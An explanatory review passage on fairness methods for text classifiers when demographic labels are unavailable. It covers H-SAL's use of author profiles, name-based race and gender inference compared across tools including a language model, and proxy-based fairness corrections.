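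*Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) compares demographic labels inferred by a pre-trained model with clusters found without supervision. It reports that the inferred labels improved a fairness metric based on true positive rates by 28.8%, compared with 20.1% for the clusters. Demographic parity, which compares how often a model makes each prediction for different groups, improved by 29.1% with the inferred labels and 4.6% with the clusters. Both methods reduced emotion recognition accuracy by 4% to 5%. Clusters can therefore provide part of the benefit of demographic labels, but how much depends on the metric.

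### Self-descriptions

On many websites, users describe themselves in profiles, which often contain clues to their nationality, education or profession even when the site has no demographic labels. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced H-SAL, which uses these profiles to decide what to remove from a text's representation.

They built on SAL (spectral attribute removal), which finds the directions in a representation that vary most with a demographic label and deletes them. H-SAL replaces the label with a vector h that represents the user's profile. Given the vector x of each text, it first computes

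Ω = (1/n) · Σᵢ xᵢhᵢᵀ

This matrix records how each number in the text vectors varies with each number in the profile vectors. A singular value decomposition then ranks directions in the text vectors by how strongly they vary with the profiles. With the top k directions as the columns of U, H-SAL replaces each x with

x − UUᵀx

The main experiments used k = 50. Only the search for directions needs profiles, so the finished classifier can process texts whose authors have no profile.

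The task was to predict whether an answer on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, had received a high score from users. The researchers left the language models unchanged and trained a simple classifier on their representations. Each class held half the answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the gap between authors from five countries on two of the sites, averaged over three language models. The gap here is twice the standard deviation of the countries' true positive rates.

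| Method | Stack Overflow, accuracy | Stack Overflow, gap | English, accuracy | English, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 67.4% | 11.5 | 59.3% | 10.1 |
| 50 random directions removed | 67.0% | 10.8 | 59.3% | 9.2 |
| SAL, with country labels | 66.8% | 3.4 | 59.5% | 9.8 |
| H-SAL, with profiles | 65.1% | 2.0 | 57.8% | 9.4 |

On the programming site Stack Overflow, H-SAL removed more than four fifths of the gap and did better than SAL, which used the actual country labels. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points, about an eighth of the classifier's advantage over guessing. On the site about the English language, H-SAL barely narrowed the gap. Removing random directions worked slightly better and did not reduce accuracy. This site also has far less data, and its test set has only 118 users from one of the countries, so its gap is measured less reliably.

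The comparison with SAL favours H-SAL in one respect, because H-SAL removed 50 directions while SAL removed only about as many as there were groups. Some of H-SAL's advantage may come from removing more information, although the random control shows that removing 50 random directions is not enough.

H-SAL depends on a chain of two correlations, one between texts and profiles and the other between profiles and the demographic attribute. Shao and colleagues show how weak such a chain can be. If the two correlations are a and b, and no correlation among the three is negative, the correlation between text and attribute is at least

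max(0, ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)))

This guarantees a correlation of at least 0.62 when a and b are both 0.9, but it doesn't guarantee a positive correlation when both are 0.7. In that case, the profiles may vary with the texts for reasons unrelated to the attribute, and H-SAL would delete the wrong directions.

Profiles also contain legitimate clues. A user who mentions a degree in linguistics may well give better answers about English, and H-SAL can't distinguish that link from a prejudice about nationality. BLIND has a similar weakness when it discounts words that are good evidence. Shao and colleagues did not compare H-SAL with BLIND or JTT, so it is unclear which method best balances removing bias against keeping useful evidence.

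### Names and inferred race

Shao and colleagues cite an earlier method that uses names instead of demographic labels. In *What's in a Name?*, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) represented each name as a vector and penalized the classifier when the probability it gave the correct occupation varied with this vector. Names that are common in the same group tend to have similar vectors, so nobody has to label each person's group. The method needs names only during training.

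A more direct approach is to infer each person's gender or race from their name and use the result as a demographic label. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested whether language models make this approach more reliable. They compared several tools on the names of 19,998 voters from North Carolina, where voter records include self-reported race. In this sample, the share of registered Democrats was 52.9 percentage points higher among Black voters than among white voters, and white voters were on average 4.3 years older. They then recalculated both differences using inferred race.

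The table includes the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 and two conventional tools. Pyethnicity is a neural network trained on voter files, and WRU combines census data on surnames with data on the area where a person lives.

| Source of race labels | Voters labelled | Labels correct | Party difference (true: 52.9 points) | Age difference (true: 4.3 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 33.8 | 10.3 |
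| Pyethnicity | 100% | 78.5% | 27.2 | 3.8 |
| WRU with census tract | 99.6% | 74.1% | 28.9 | 1.6 |
| Haiku, with pyethnicity for missing labels | 100% | 78.1% | 26.7 | 4.2 |

The percentages in the two middle columns cover voters who reported being white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Haiku's labels were the most accurate, but largely because it labelled the easier names. On voters that both tools labelled, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time and Haiku 89.3%. Haiku gave no usable label for 75% of Black voters. Those it marked "Unknown" were older than average, which is the main reason it more than doubled the age difference.

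More accurate labels did not reliably lead to better estimates. Pyethnicity labelled voters more accurately than WRU but had a larger error in the party difference. Filling in Haiku's missing labels almost eliminated the error in the age difference but increased the error in the party difference. The best estimate of the party difference, 54.1 points, came from WRU with county data, which labelled only 70.7% of voters correctly. For that estimate, Pipal and colleagues used WRU's probabilities instead of its most likely label, together with BIRDiE, a statistical model that estimates race and party jointly.

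None of the three language models tested is among the strongest now available, so newer ones may infer race more accurately. But refusals can still skew the results, and they depend on how the request is worded. With one wording, Haiku refused 99% of names.

The same problem affects measurements of fairness, because a TPR gap is also a difference between groups. Suppose a tool infers the wrong gender at random for 10% of the women and 10% of the men in De-Arteaga and colleagues' surgeon example, where 14.6% of the surgeons were women. About 39% of the people it labels as women would then be men. The measured gap would fall from 16.5 points to 9.7, which could lead a developer to think the classifier is much fairer than it is.

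*Weak Proxies Are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion through theoretical analysis. Treating inferred attributes as true ones can make a model look fairer or less fair than it is. The paper corrects for this by combining three suitable proxies, which need not be accurate. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the correction worked with proxies that were right only 68.85% of the time. The paper also presents less accurate proxies as an advantage because they reveal less about any one person.

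BIRDiE's correction assumes that, among people of the same race in the same area, the outcome doesn't depend on the name. That may be reasonable for party registration but not for a classifier that receives the name as part of a biography.

Gender is often easier to infer than race. In a sample of political scientists, most of them with Western names, every name-based tool agreed with a human coder on at least 97% of the people it labelled. For 10,000 Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet, the tool with the widest coverage matched the name's majority gender only 70.4% of the time. A substitute based on names can therefore work well for most of a dataset but fail for one group in it.

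### Choosing between the substitutes

Orgad and Belinkov developed BLIND because most other methods require developers to know the type of bias in advance. DAFair still has this requirement, because someone has to write sentences about gender or dialect. H-SAL and name-based methods require additional personal information, and labels inferred from it may raise the same legal problems as recorded labels.

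| Substitute | What developers need besides texts and task labels | When it may miss a disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| JTT and BLIND | Nothing | The group has few distinctive mistakes, or other mistakes outnumber them |
| Neighbourhoods of mistakes | Nothing | The group's texts are scattered among those of other people |
| DAFair | Sentences describing each group | Nobody thought of the group |
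| D-Bias | A list of identity words | The group's texts contain few words linked to the list |
| H-SAL | Profiles of the authors | Profiles contain little information about the attribute |
| Name-based methods | Names | Several groups share the same names |

A developer who already suspects that an occupation classifier disadvantages women has good reason to try DAFair before BLIND. Naming gender takes almost no effort, and the DAFair study found a clearer reduction in the gender gap than with BLIND, for a similar loss of accuracy. However, prototypes about men and women don't address the model's use of clues to age or religion. BLIND might reduce reliance on those clues too, but the experiments on biographies measured only gender.

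The substitutes also differ in how they respond to wrong task labels. Unlike the weights in JTT and BLIND, the part of DAFair that reduces bias doesn't depend on task labels, and neither does H-SAL's search for directions. Random labelling errors should therefore not misdirect DAFair or H-SAL, although they would still affect the classifier as usual. If the labels are prejudiced, DAFair could counteract some of the harm by making it harder for the model to connect a dialect with rudeness. This is a prediction, because DAFair's published tests used only the emoji-labelled tweets and the biographies.
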